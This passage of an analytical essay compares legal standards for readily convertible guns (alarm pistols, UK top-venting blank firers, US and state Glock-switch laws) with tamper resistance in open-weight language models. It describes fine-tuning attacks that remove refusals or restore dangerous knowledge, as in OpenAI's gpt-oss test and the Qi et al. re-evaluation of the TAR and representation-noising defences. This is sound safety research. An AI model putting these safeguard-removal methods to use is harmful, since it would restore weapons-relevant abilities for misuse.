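An alarm pistol looks and handles like a real handgun but fires only blanks, irritants or signal cartridges. Unlike an acoustic weapon, it was never a real gun. Its maker blocks the barrel and usually builds the rest from metal too weak for live ammunition. This should be a better barrier than an obstruction in a military rifle, but in practice much depended on the manufacturer. Florquin and King report that Turkish makers tended to use strong materials, and that converted Turkish alarm pistols became the most common type in Europe from about 2010. In 2014 these pistols made up 11 percent of the firearms that Sweden's national forensic center investigated.

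Governments first tried banning individual models. Lithuania banned imports of a Russian alarm pistol, the Baikal IZH-79-8, in January 2007, and traffickers turned to Italian models. Lithuania brought the problem under control only in 2011, when it required owners to register all alarm guns. By 2010, criminals in the Netherlands had used at least 1,500 Tanfoglio GT 28s, an Italian model. Tanfoglio stopped making the pistol, but near-identical copies, mostly or entirely from Turkey, replaced it.

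Turkey set its own manufacturing standards in 2008, but only for pistols sold domestically. Turkish companies kept exporting models that were easier to convert, and smugglers brought some of them back into the country. A 2015 amendment was meant to close this gap, but it still seems to have allowed some exports that did not meet the standard.

*Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2019/69* replaced the model-by-model approach with a general standard that member states had to adopt by January 17, 2020. The standard combines added obstructions with changes to the design itself. The barrel must contain permanent barriers, and removing or altering the barrel must ruin the whole device. The chamber and barrel must be misaligned so that the pistol cannot load and fire live ammunition, and none of the essential components may be usable in a real firearm. A pistol that does not meet the standard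 is legally a firearm.

Forensic experts in Spain, France, Germany and the Netherlands told Jongleux and Florquin that these requirements would make conversion very complicated for anyone without heavy machinery and specialist skills. However, they were judging the specification and had no record of how often compliant pistols were converted in practice. Officials also saw a weakness in letting importers have a model certified in any member state, because importers may choose the cheapest testing body, which could be the least demanding. It was not clear whether a country could import a model that another country had already found easy to convert.

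Here too, police operations overlapped with the change in the rules. In 2016 the first phase of Operation Bosphorus, which traced buyers of Turkish alarm pistols through Bulgarian sales records, led to 245 arrests and the seizure of 556 alarm weapons. Only 131 of these had been converted, so counting all 556 as conversions would overstate the number about fourfold. Police had carried out two more phases by 2019.

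### Britain and the top-venting pistol

Britain's recent experience comes closest to a test of one design, the top-venting pistol, which has a fully blocked barrel and releases its gas upward. Front-venting pistols release gas through the muzzle, and in 2018 Florquin and King described them as typically easier to convert. British adults can buy top-venting models without a license if they are not readily convertible, and sellers must leave at least half of the visible surface a bright color.

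Top-venting pistols, supposedly harder to convert, became common crime guns anyway. In October 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that police had recovered 800 converted top-venting pistols since 2021. Shooters had fired them in 64 incidents in the previous year, compared with 42 for guns built to be lethal, and had used them in at least four killings in two years. The agency and police chiefs commissioned tests of four Turkish brands, Retay, Ekol, Ceonic ISSC and Blow, and concluded that someone without specialist skills could convert them with common household tools. Every model tested fired improvised live ammunition.

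The V Series lacks such tests. However, the agency published only its conclusion, without saying how many people attempted a conversion or how long it took. It also did not say whether the pistols met the EU's 2019 standard, so the result does not show that the directive failed. The number of recovered weapons may reflect a few busy workshops more than widespread home conversion, since police found more than 400 converted weapons while investigating one crime group.

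The tests showed that the pistols were readily convertible, which meant they were already illegal under British law. The agency told importers and shops to stop selling them, and police held an amnesty in February 2025. Owners handed in 2,962 guns, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Nearly 3,000 top-venting blank firers handed during national gun amnesty* (2025).

In September 2025 the National Crime Agency extended the action to five models from the Italian company Bruni. Police had recovered about 70 converted examples of these models since 2022. Some of those recoveries came before the ban on the Turkish brands, so not all of them can be explained by criminals moving on from those brands. British police had already seized 170 converted revolvers of another Bruni model between 2007 and 2009, and Britain banned that model in 2010. A second amnesty, in February 2026, brought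 in more than 1,300 guns, as the NPCC's *More than 1,300 firearms handed in during national amnesty* (2026) reports.

The import ban's effect on shootings is still hard to judge. Britain's ballistics intelligence service predicted in 2024 that converted top-venting pistols would probably be used in most future gun violence. In *Stopping imports of firearms through collaboration*, the NPCC expects the ban to reduce the threat significantly but describes two gaps in the data. Police send recovered guns and cartridge cases to the service after a delay, and the service has no material to examine from some recorded shootings.

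GTI (2026), a British gun-trade magazine, reports that firearms offenses in England and Wales fell by about nine percent in the year to September 2025, and that January 2026 had the fewest shootings since 2018. But gun crime had already been falling for several years, and these totals include every kind of firearm. A count of shootings with converted blank-firing pistols would be much more useful, because it could be compared with the 64 from before the ban.

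### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Where the barrier was | Did conversion move to other models? | What happened to old stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-bolt guns | In the mechanism, after makers changed to closed bolts | No data | ATF exempted most of it, and some was still in dispute in 2023 |
| AR-15 | In the receiver and fire-control parts | No data | ATF exempted early auto sears, within limits |
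| Deactivated and acoustic guns | Disabled parts or an obstruction added to a real gun | Yes, from acoustic weapons to Flobert guns | Owners could keep older deactivated guns |
| Blank-firing pistols | Blocked barrels together with weaker construction | Yes, in Lithuania and the Netherlands | British amnesties brought in more than 4,200 |

A barrier built into the working mechanism should last longer than an added block, because a converter can remove the block but has to rebuild the mechanism. The European guns give this some support. Acoustic weapons and properly deactivated guns both started as real firearms, but the organized trade favored acoustic weapons, which had a working mechanism behind an obstruction. By this reasoning, the V Series is vulnerable because it appears to rely on an added obstruction.

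But whether a barrier was built in or added later does not explain everything. The AR-15's barrier was built in, and interchangeable parts got around it. Alarm pistols were built with weak metal, and converters managed with it or chose brands that used better metal. The muzzle-loaders were real guns that vendors had altered after manufacture, yet criminals mostly left them alone. The amount of work left for the converter seems a better guide, and the easiest alternative on sale matters just as much. An alarm pistol that takes an afternoon to convert is unattractive if another takes ten minutes, but quite attractive if nothing easier is available.

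That would also explain why general rules did better than bans on single models. Lithuania's ban on one pistol moved the trade to others, while registration of all alarm guns curbed it. Registration controls buyers and doesn't change the gun, so Lithuania's success is not evidence for better design. The EU's 2019 standard is a general rule about design that sets the same minimum for every alarm pistol, but there is too little evidence since it took effect to show whether it has worked as well.

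Guns already on the market have been the hardest part of the problem to fix. In January 2017 Spanish police seized more than 10,000 deactivated rifles from dealers who had acquired them legally before Spain tightened its standards in 2011. Britain's guidance on *Deactivated firearms* still lets owners of guns deactivated before the EU rules obtain a certificate valid only within the country. Even when police know which guns to look for, they recover few of them. German investigators established that one criminal group had bought as many as 846 convertible guns, but they had found only 74 by mid-2019.

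## When a product counts as readily converted

Enough work will defeat almost any barrier to conversion, so a law on convertible guns has to define how much work a conversion can take and still count as easy. American courts have been deciding this since the 1970s, mostly based on the time and equipment required. Four states have recently set their own standards for pistols. Open-weight models have no comparable legal standard, but most of the factors that judges consider have a counterpart that researchers can measure.

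### Hours, tools and skill in federal law

Two federal statutes use the word "readily". The National Firearms Act applies to weapons that a person can readily restore to automatic fire. The Gun Control Act of 1968, which regulates ordinary firearms, also covers objects such as starter pistols if someone can readily convert them to fire a bullet. Neither act sets a limit in hours or dollars, so judges have had to decide case by case what "readily" means.

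| Case | Work the conversion needed | Did the gun meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. 16,179 Molso Italian .22 Caliber Winler Derringer Convertible Starter Guns* (1971) | No more than 12 minutes | Yes |
| *United States v. Smith* (1973) | About an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) | A master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment | No |
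| *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (Sixth Circuit, 2006) | No more than six hours, with all the parts present | Yes |
| *United States v. TRW Rifle* (Ninth Circuit, 2006) | About two hours with ordinary tools | Yes |

The results are stricter on gun owners than the everyday meaning of "readily" suggests. The court in *Smith* counted a restoration as ready even though it took a full day in a machine shop. The two TRW cases concerned M14 military rifles, and the courts easily found that restorations taking two hours or six qualified. The government lost in 1980 because the work needed rare skill and very expensive equipment. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Smith*, since a properly equipped machine shop is expensive too. One possible explanation is that machine shops are much easier to find than master gunsmiths.

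ATF drew on these cases when it added a definition of "readily" to its regulations in 2022. A process meets the definition if it is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, even if a faster method exists. ATF listed eight factors to consider: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, the extent of the change, and whether the process would damage the gun. It did not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold, so two examiners could agree on every fact about a conversion and still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

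In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the rule containing this definition against a challenge to the rule as a whole. The dispute was about kits of parts for building guns at home, which ATF had begun to regulate as firearms. The Court's main example was a kit that someone who had never seen one before assembled into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. The justices did not need to decide how much longer assembly could take before a kit stopped counting as a firearm, and they did not rule on the eight factors individually.

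The definition survived, but it is a regulation, so ATF can rewrite it without an act of Congress. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to review the gun rules issued under the previous administration, including this one.

### The state definitions

A factory-made Glock falls outside both federal phrases. It has never fired automatically, so it cannot be "restored" to automatic fire, at least on the reading ATF adopted in its open-bolt rulings. The Gun Control Act's wording on conversion is about making something able to fire bullets, which a Glock already does. Federal law therefore bans the switch and the converted pistol but allows the sale of the unconverted pistol.

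California, New York, Connecticut and Maryland have closed this gap with very similar definitions. Each state's definition covers only semi-automatic pistols with a cruciform trigger bar, and counts one as convertible if a person can readily convert it, by hand or with common household tools, by attaching a switch. The reference to household tools fixes in advance one of ATF's eight factors, equipment.

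New York's list of household tools runs from screwdrivers and pliers to hacksaws, files and electric drills, according to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters*, a bulletin for police commanders. The enacted text in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026) has almost the same list, but introduces it with the word "includes", which leaves room for other tools. An official bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) adds a knife. Because these lists are broad, a redesigned pistol has to withstand a good deal of work to avoid counting as readily converted. New York's legislature made that standard harder to meet by adding files and rotary tools, which an earlier State Senate draft had left out.

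None of the definitions limits time, skill or money. These factors can matter only through the word "readily", which all four states kept. Suppose a conversion needed only the listed tools but took an amateur two days. A maker could argue that the conversion was not "ready", and a prosecutor could respond by citing the eight hours in *Smith*.

The states also differ on how much alteration to the pistol itself their definitions allow. New York's covers a pistol that someone can readily alter so that a switch will then convert it, and preparatory work with household tools counts. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2025) analyzes a June 2025 version of that state's bill, which covered pistols that a switch converts without any further machining or change to the trigger mechanism. One reading of the reports about adapted switches for the V Series is that the user also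 has to alter the gun. If so, New York's wording could cover a V Series pistol that California's would leave out.

| State | What the law prohibits | Start of the ban | Effect of a tab or notch that blocks a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sales by licensed dealers | July 1, 2026 | In the June 2025 version, a notch of molded polymer never exempted a pistol |
| New York | Sales by dealers and gunsmiths | May 31, 2027 | No exemption if household tools can remove it |
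| Connecticut | Import, advertising and sale of pistols made from October 1, 2026 | Blocked by a court | Exempts a pistol if it shields the trigger bar from a switch |
| Maryland | Making, selling, buying, receiving or transferring | January 1, 2027 | No exemption if household tools can readily remove it |

California also gave makers a reason to redesign. Dealers there can sell only handguns on a state roster of tested models, and new semi-automatics need extra safety features to join it. CalMatters' *AB 1127* (2025) summarizes an exception for certain older pistols already on the roster. A maker can change the features that make such a pistol convertible and have it retested without adding the newer safety features, as long as it changes nothing else and submits the pistol before January 1, 2027. Most of the changes in Glock's Gen6 have nothing to do with switches, so Glock would find it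 hard to present the Gen6 as an old model with only the conversion problem fixed.

### A tab that comes off

The last column of the table shows where the states disagree most. The simplest way to obstruct a switch is to put a piece of material where the switch goes. Under the earlier New York draft, a polymer notch molded into the frame did not count as preventing ready conversion, no matter how well it worked. Under a different New York State Senate bill, a tab did not exempt the pistol if a person could readily remove it with common household tools. New York and Maryland both enacted versions of this conditional rule.

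The condition gives a practical test for whether a barrier is added or built in. A barrier is added if someone can remove it and still have a working pistol that accepts a switch, even if the factory molded it into the frame. It is built in if removing it ruins the pistol or requires rebuilding the trigger mechanism. The date and method of manufacture do not matter. This is better than the flat rule in the earlier draft, which would have given a maker no credit for a notch that was difficult to remove.

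Connecticut's law is more permissive. Milks (2026), in *New State Firearm Bans!*, explains that it exempts a pistol with a tab or other piece of material that shields the trigger bar, so that fitting a switch does not readily convert the gun. Milks concludes that makers who add such a shield can keep selling in the state. The same V Series pistol might therefore be legal in Connecticut and illegal in New York, depending on how firmly its obstruction is attached, which no public test has settled.

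### Who decides which pistols count

The word "readily" leaves dealers unsure what they may sell, so New York and Maryland both instructed their state police to publish lists of prohibited models. The New York chiefs' bulletin calls that state's list "the practical key to enforcement" and advises departments to rely on it instead of judging models themselves. The New York state police must publish the list before the law's effective date, which could mean August 25, 2026, when the first provisions took effect, or May 31, 2027, when the sales ban begins. Neither state appears to have published a list yet.

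Connecticut's law left the same uncertainty. Target Sports USA (2026), a gun retailer, told customers in June that the state had given no guidance on whether the Gen6 and V Series qualified for the exemption. Glock sued on September 21, arguing that the law should not apply to its pistols and was unconstitutionally vague if it did. According to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*, the company said it had to sue because officials gave no clear answer when it asked whether certain pistols broke the law. Glock's objection to the lack of an answer has some merit, since a maker that has redesigned a product to satisfy a law needs to know whether it has succeeded. But officials would have needed test results to answer reliably, and Glock was in a good position to commission tests.

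Judge Kari Dooley blocked the Connecticut sales ban on September 30, seven hours before it was due to take effect. Huffman (2026), in *Another Brick in the Wall*, reproduces a news report that quotes the order as finding the provisions "likely unconstitutional under the Second Amendment". Dooley based the ruling on the right to bear arms, not on vagueness, and applied the test from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision that requires a government to show that a gun law fits the country's history of firearms regulation.

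The ruling relied partly on the law's exemption for pistols made before October 1, 2026. Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, quotes Dooley's objection that the state had "no adequate explanation" for leaving a pistol made on September 30 unregulated while restricting the same pistol made a day later. Legislators often exempt older products to spare their owners, but here the exemption weakened the state's claim that the pistols were dangerous. The injunction is preliminary, and Connecticut is still defending the law. It also leaves Glock's original question unanswered, because the judge did not have to decide which pistols can be readily converted.

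A federal court in Maryland reached the opposite result within days. Focal News' *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Bennett declined in October to block that state's law. Glock and other makers filed another suit there in November. One of them, Shadow Systems, says California's ban has cost it 11 percent of its business, nearly $3.8 million a year. Gun-rights groups have also sued in Buffalo, New York, arguing that Glocks do not differ meaningfully from other semi-automatics (Vielkind, *Gun Groups Sue Over NY Law*, 2026). All these cases could end without a ruling on how hard a V Series pistol is to convert.

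### A budget for altering weights

A developer releasing an open-weight model faces a problem similar to Glock's. The developer may call its safeguards robust, but "robust" has no agreed meaning until someone specifies the resources a person would need to remove the safeguards by altering the weights.

Tamper resistance can be defined as the smallest tampering budget at which a stated harmful ability returns while the model keeps its general usefulness. Let *θ* stand for the released weights and *a* for a way of altering them, with cost *c(a)*. Let *H* be the altered model's score on a test of the harmful ability, and *U* its score on a test of general usefulness. The tester chooses a threshold for each, *h* and *u*. Tamper resistance is then

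$$R(\theta) = \min_a \{\, c(a) : H(a(\theta)) \ge h \ \text{ and } \ U(a(\theta)) \ge u \,\}$$

The tester finds the cheapest alteration that raises the harmful score to *h* while keeping usefulness at or above *u*. The usefulness condition is necessary because it is easy to wreck a model. An altered model that answers every dangerous request with nonsense no longer refuses, but it is useless. ATF's last factor, whether conversion would damage the gun, has the same purpose.

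Each of the eight legal factors has a rough equivalent for weights:

| ATF's factor | Equivalent for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Time | Training steps, and hours of human work |
| Ease | Number of failed attempts before one succeeds |
| Expertise | Whether a beginner can do it from public instructions, or only a specialist |
| Equipment | Type and amount of computing |
| Availability of parts | Number of training examples, and whether they are public |
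| Expense | Total cost in dollars |
| Extent of the change | Share of the weights that has to change |
| Damage | Loss of general usefulness |

Time, as a measure, needs the most care when applied to model weights. The eight hours in *Smith* were hours of someone's labor. A fine-tuning run can last a week while the person who started it does something else, so a long run is a smaller obstacle than the same number of hours in a workshop. Expertise is also hard to measure, because software that automates the work can suddenly let a beginner do a specialist's task. Even a budget in dollars goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, so a test result should include the date as well as the cost.

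The definition also differs from the legal one in which methods matter. ATF's "readily" covers any reasonably quick method, and an examiner does not have to find the quickest. For weights, the cheapest method matters most, because once somebody publishes it everyone else can use it. Testers can try only the methods they know, so no test can establish the true minimum cost. If one method removes a model's safeguards for $200, tamper resistance is at most $200, but even if every known method fails at that budget, someone may later find one that works for less.

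A single number can mislead because the budget has several parts. One person might make up for a lack of skill by buying more computing power, and another might need less of it because they have better data. A practical test sets a limit on each part and reports whether the safeguards held within those limits. New York's law sets the equipment limit by listing household tools. For a model, the equivalent might be one ordinary graphics card and free software.

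### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of how well a model keeps refusing, the released model complies with 2 percent of the harmful requests. The developer counts safety removal as successful if the altered model complies with at least 80 percent and keeps at least 95 percent of its original score on general tasks.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Beginner with public instructions | Experienced engineer |
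| Training examples | 200 | 10,000 |
| Training steps | 500 | 20,000 |
| Computing | One rented processor for a day | Eight rented processors for a week |
| Cost | $100 | $5,000 |
| Harmful requests answered | 25% | 85% |
| Usefulness kept | 97% | 96% |
| Did the safeguard hold? | Yes | No |

The model passes at $100 and fails at $5,000. Another $100 attempt might reach 90 percent compliance but keep only 60 percent of the model's usefulness. The safeguard would still hold, because the person would have a much worse model than the one they downloaded. If the developer then tested a $1,000 budget and the safeguard held again, the cheapest known method would cost more than $1,000 and no more than $5,000.

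Whether that is good enough depends on who the developer is worried about. A cost of a few thousand dollars would deter a curious teenager but would hardly trouble a criminal group. If the group shared the altered weights with 5,000 people, the cost would be about $1 per person.

The choice of thresholds can also decide the result. If the developer had required 90 percent compliance for removal to count, the same model would have passed, even though it complied with 85 percent of harmful requests at $5,000. A developer should fix the thresholds before the test and publish the scores as well as the verdict. Fine-tuning results vary from run to run, so a fair test also repeats each attempt several times. It counts the most successful attempt, because a person trying to remove a safeguard needs to succeed only once.

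### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published a test of this kind on its own product. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights, as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an opponent with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, far more than earlier safety removals had cost.

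The team first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for producing the desired kind of answer. They then trained it to be more capable in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on specialist tasks and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests that involve breaking into a practice system. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

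The altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the capability level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models, and on most of the biology tests some existing open model scored about as well. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the weights.

Under the definition above, whether gpt-oss passes depends on which harmful ability the tester names. If the ability is answering dangerous requests, the safeguard failed, because OpenAI trained the refusals away. If the ability is reaching the "High" level in biology or hacking, the model passed at a budget of millions of dollars. But it passed because it was not capable enough, and nothing in its design resisted the training, so a stronger model with the same safeguards could fail.

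The study tried only one very large budget, so it can't show how small a budget would produce a lesser but still worrying result. It also covered only two fields and the training methods that OpenAI's researchers chose. Outsiders can download the model and try their own methods, but they can't repeat the study exactly without OpenAI's specialist data. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues' TAMPERBENCH partly addresses that problem by applying a common set of modifications to many models.

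The comparison with other open models has a further weakness. If a release is acceptable whenever it adds only a little to what people can already download, each new model raises the baseline for the next. Many small increases could then lead to a very dangerous open model without any release failing the test. Comparing each model with a fixed level, as OpenAI also did, avoids this. Gun law also uses a fixed standard, so a readily convertible pistol does not become legal because shops already sell others like it.

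OpenAI's result also applies to one model at one time. Open models have become much stronger since August 2025, and a developer would need to repeat the test for each major release. Moonshot's 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro was narrower and measured only how much hacking ability the model lost when the company left hacking data out of training. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would also include trying to train that ability back in.

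## Training weights to resist modification

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had no built-in resistance to further training, but since 2022 other researchers have tried to build such resistance into a model's weights. Before releasing a model, developers using the main approach repeatedly simulate an attempt to remove the safeguard and adjust the original weights until the attempt works poorly.

Training weights to resist modification can work in principle because the result of fine-tuning depends on where it starts. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error fastest, and then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Two models that give the same answers can respond very differently to the same hundred training steps because the gradients around their weights differ. Ordinary safety training changes a model's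 current answers without controlling those gradients, which helps explain why refusals take so little fine-tuning to remove.

### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed making a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that a person would do just as well starting from random weights. An equivalent pistol would be so hard to convert that building a machine gun from raw metal would take no more work.

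They measured the head start that a released model gives. Let *θ* be the released weights, *θ_r* random weights, *D_n* a set of *n* examples of the harmful task, *f* a method of fine-tuning and *M* the score that results. The head start is

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Each maximum is the best score among the methods the person has the resources to try. An ideal self-destructing model has a head start of zero or less. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for compute but tested only the one for data.

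Their experiment used a tiny language model that classified professional biographies. They tried to keep its ability to identify a person's profession while blocking it from learning to identify gender. They first had to replace the pronouns, because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. In an inner loop, a simulated user fine-tuned the model to identify gender. An outer loop then changed the original weights so that the fine-tuned model would be worse at it.

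The blocked model learned to identify gender no better than a random model, even when the researchers tried 50 fine-tuning runs to find the best settings, and it still identified professions well. An older method, which removed gender information without simulating later training, made no difference after fine-tuning. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough for the model to resist up to 1,000 real ones.

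A model that sorts biographies is very different from a chatbot. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged both limitations and warned that developers might trust the mechanism too much.

### Tamper-resistant training, step by step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion weights. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a scrambling of its internal activity on dangerous subjects. This first safeguard does not need to be durable. The developer then repeats the following cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

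1. Fine-tune a temporary version of the model for up to 64 steps on harmful material, as a person removing the safeguard would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how harmful the altered version has become at several points along the way.
3. Calculate which change to the altered weights would make that version less harmful, and apply the same change to the original weights.
4. Adjust the original weights to preserve ordinary ability as well, then discard the altered version and start again.

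The third step is an approximation, because tracing how every original weight influenced the outcome through all 64 fine-tuning steps would take too much computation for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the effect of fine-tuning as a fixed amount added to the original weights, so they can apply a correction computed for the altered weights to the original ones.

The whole procedure searches for the weights that minimize

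$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

As in the definition of tamper resistance, *θ* is the released weights, *a* is a way of altering them, and *a(θ)* is the altered model. *A* is the set of simulated modifications, and 𝔼 is the average over modifications drawn from it. *L_TR* is low when the altered model stays harmless on *D_TR*, a set of texts on the dangerous subject. *L_retain* is low when the unaltered model keeps its ability on *D_retain*, a set of harmless texts. The two *λ* values set the balance between these aims, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

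The second part of the objective is itself a sum:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here *x* is harmless text, *L_LM* is the usual error in predicting the next token, *h_θ(x)* is the model's internal activity as it processes *x*, and *θ₀* is the model with only its first safeguard. The squared term penalizes differences from *θ₀* in how the model processes harmless text.

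The choice of *L_TR* turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had simply tried to make the simulated user's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with Llama, the error shot up for the first few steps of fine-tuning and then quickly fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore maximizes the entropy of the altered model's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

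where *p_i* is the probability that the model assigns to token *i*. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which means the prediction is no better than a random guess. With this objective, the error eventually stayed high through the whole simulated run. For refusals, *L_TR* is low when the altered model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

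Tamirisa and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything directly hazardous, and random guessing scores 25 percent. They tried 26 ways of fine-tuning the biosecurity model and 24 for each of the other two, usually for 500 steps.

| Score (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
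|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Dangerous knowledge, TAR model as released | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Dangerous knowledge, TAR model after modification (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous knowledge, best rival method after modification (average) | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR model | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

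With only the first safeguard, the biosecurity score returned to 61.6 percent after modification, so the rehearsal accounts for most of the resistance. Longer rehearsals gave longer protection. In one test, a model that had rehearsed 64 steps kept the error above 7 for 1,000 steps of modification, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a thousand.

TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a lot for a developer trying to compete with other open models. Legitimate fine-tuning still worked in the one subject the researchers tried. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and its biosecurity score by only 2. But when TAR blocks a modification, the altered model's general ability is also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the tamperer's problem, though they admit that honest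 users would have to keep the restricted subject out of their data, which might be difficult for a hospital fine-tuning a model on notes about infectious diseases.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. Its impressive results are therefore limited to protecting against dangerous knowledge, which is less like the pistol case than protecting refusals is.

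### Noise and self-destruction

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to protect the weights without rehearsing the modification. A model processes text in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called a representation. Evidence from earlier research suggests that safety training leaves the representations of harmful text mostly intact and steers the model around them. Representation noising tries to scramble them by minimizing

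$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term keeps the error on harmless text low. *L_noise* measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it makes those representations look more random. The last term has a minus sign, so the training increases the model's error on harmful answers. The constants *α* and *β* set the balance among the terms. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating the information behind harmful ones.

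This is meant to make relearning difficult, since a person would need enough data and training to rebuild the scrambled representations. In the first tests it seemed to work very well. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the protected model reached only 0.12 or 0.13. The protected model's scores on general tests stayed within about two points of the original's. The protection disappeared when the researchers left the earliest layers unchanged, which suggests that the scrambling has to include those layers.

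Rosati and colleagues also reported that more forceful fine-tuning could defeat the method, as could fine-tuning on harmful questions other than those used to build the defence. The second weakness seems more serious in practice, because a developer can't choose which data other people use.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took up Henderson and colleagues' idea in a different form. Their method, SEAM, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. Let *g_h* be the gradient for harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient for ordinary ones. A harmful fine-tuning step of size *η* changes the weights by −*η g_h*, so the error *L_b* on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

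$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, (g_h \cdot g_b)$$

SEAM trains the weights so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, and the ordinary error goes up. SEAM also pushes the model further away from harmful answers, so a person needs more steps to reach them and does more damage to the model.

SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average general score only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. After the strongest harmful fine-tuning, that score fell below 30 percent, close to guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10 percent while its general score stayed above 30 percent, and no modification in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate test on kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training, the mildest modification produced 11.7 percent harmfulness with a general score of 49.7 percent. This harmfulness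 was slightly over their limit but well below the unprotected model's 27.1 percent.

SEAM makes it hard to keep the altered model useful, which corresponds to the last factor on ATF's list, damage to the gun. But unlike someone who ruins a pistol, someone who ruins a copy of the weights still has the original file. They lose only computing time and can try again with gentler settings, so SEAM has to work across the whole range of settings, from the mildest to the most forceful. Wang and colleagues tried a few modifications to get around it and failed, but they leave more determined attempts to future work and have not tested very large models.

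### The durability re-evaluation

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and representation noising on the protected weights published by each method's developers. Almost all of their fine-tuning stayed within the range that each team had claimed its method could resist. In the first published version, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted 28 modifications and up to 5,000 steps.

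The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples and run each test five times. The original test of representation noising had always presented the examples in the same order, so it produced a single result. At the two more forceful settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR's results changed just as much. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two modifications failed completely and that a third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated the tests over five runs, the best attempt with each of the three exceeded 60 percent, not far below the original model's score. The published figures for both methods fell within the range they found, so the original tests were accurate but happened to record runs in which the defences did well.

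Switching to widely used training software or slightly adjusting the settings made the modifications succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR partly depends on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, which would damage the model before it could relearn anything. If so, more stable training would overcome much of TAR's protection.

Qi and colleagues also found that the first TAR model still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. It did no better than guessing on the standard test, but without any change to its weights, it scored above 45 percent when they put the same questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers.

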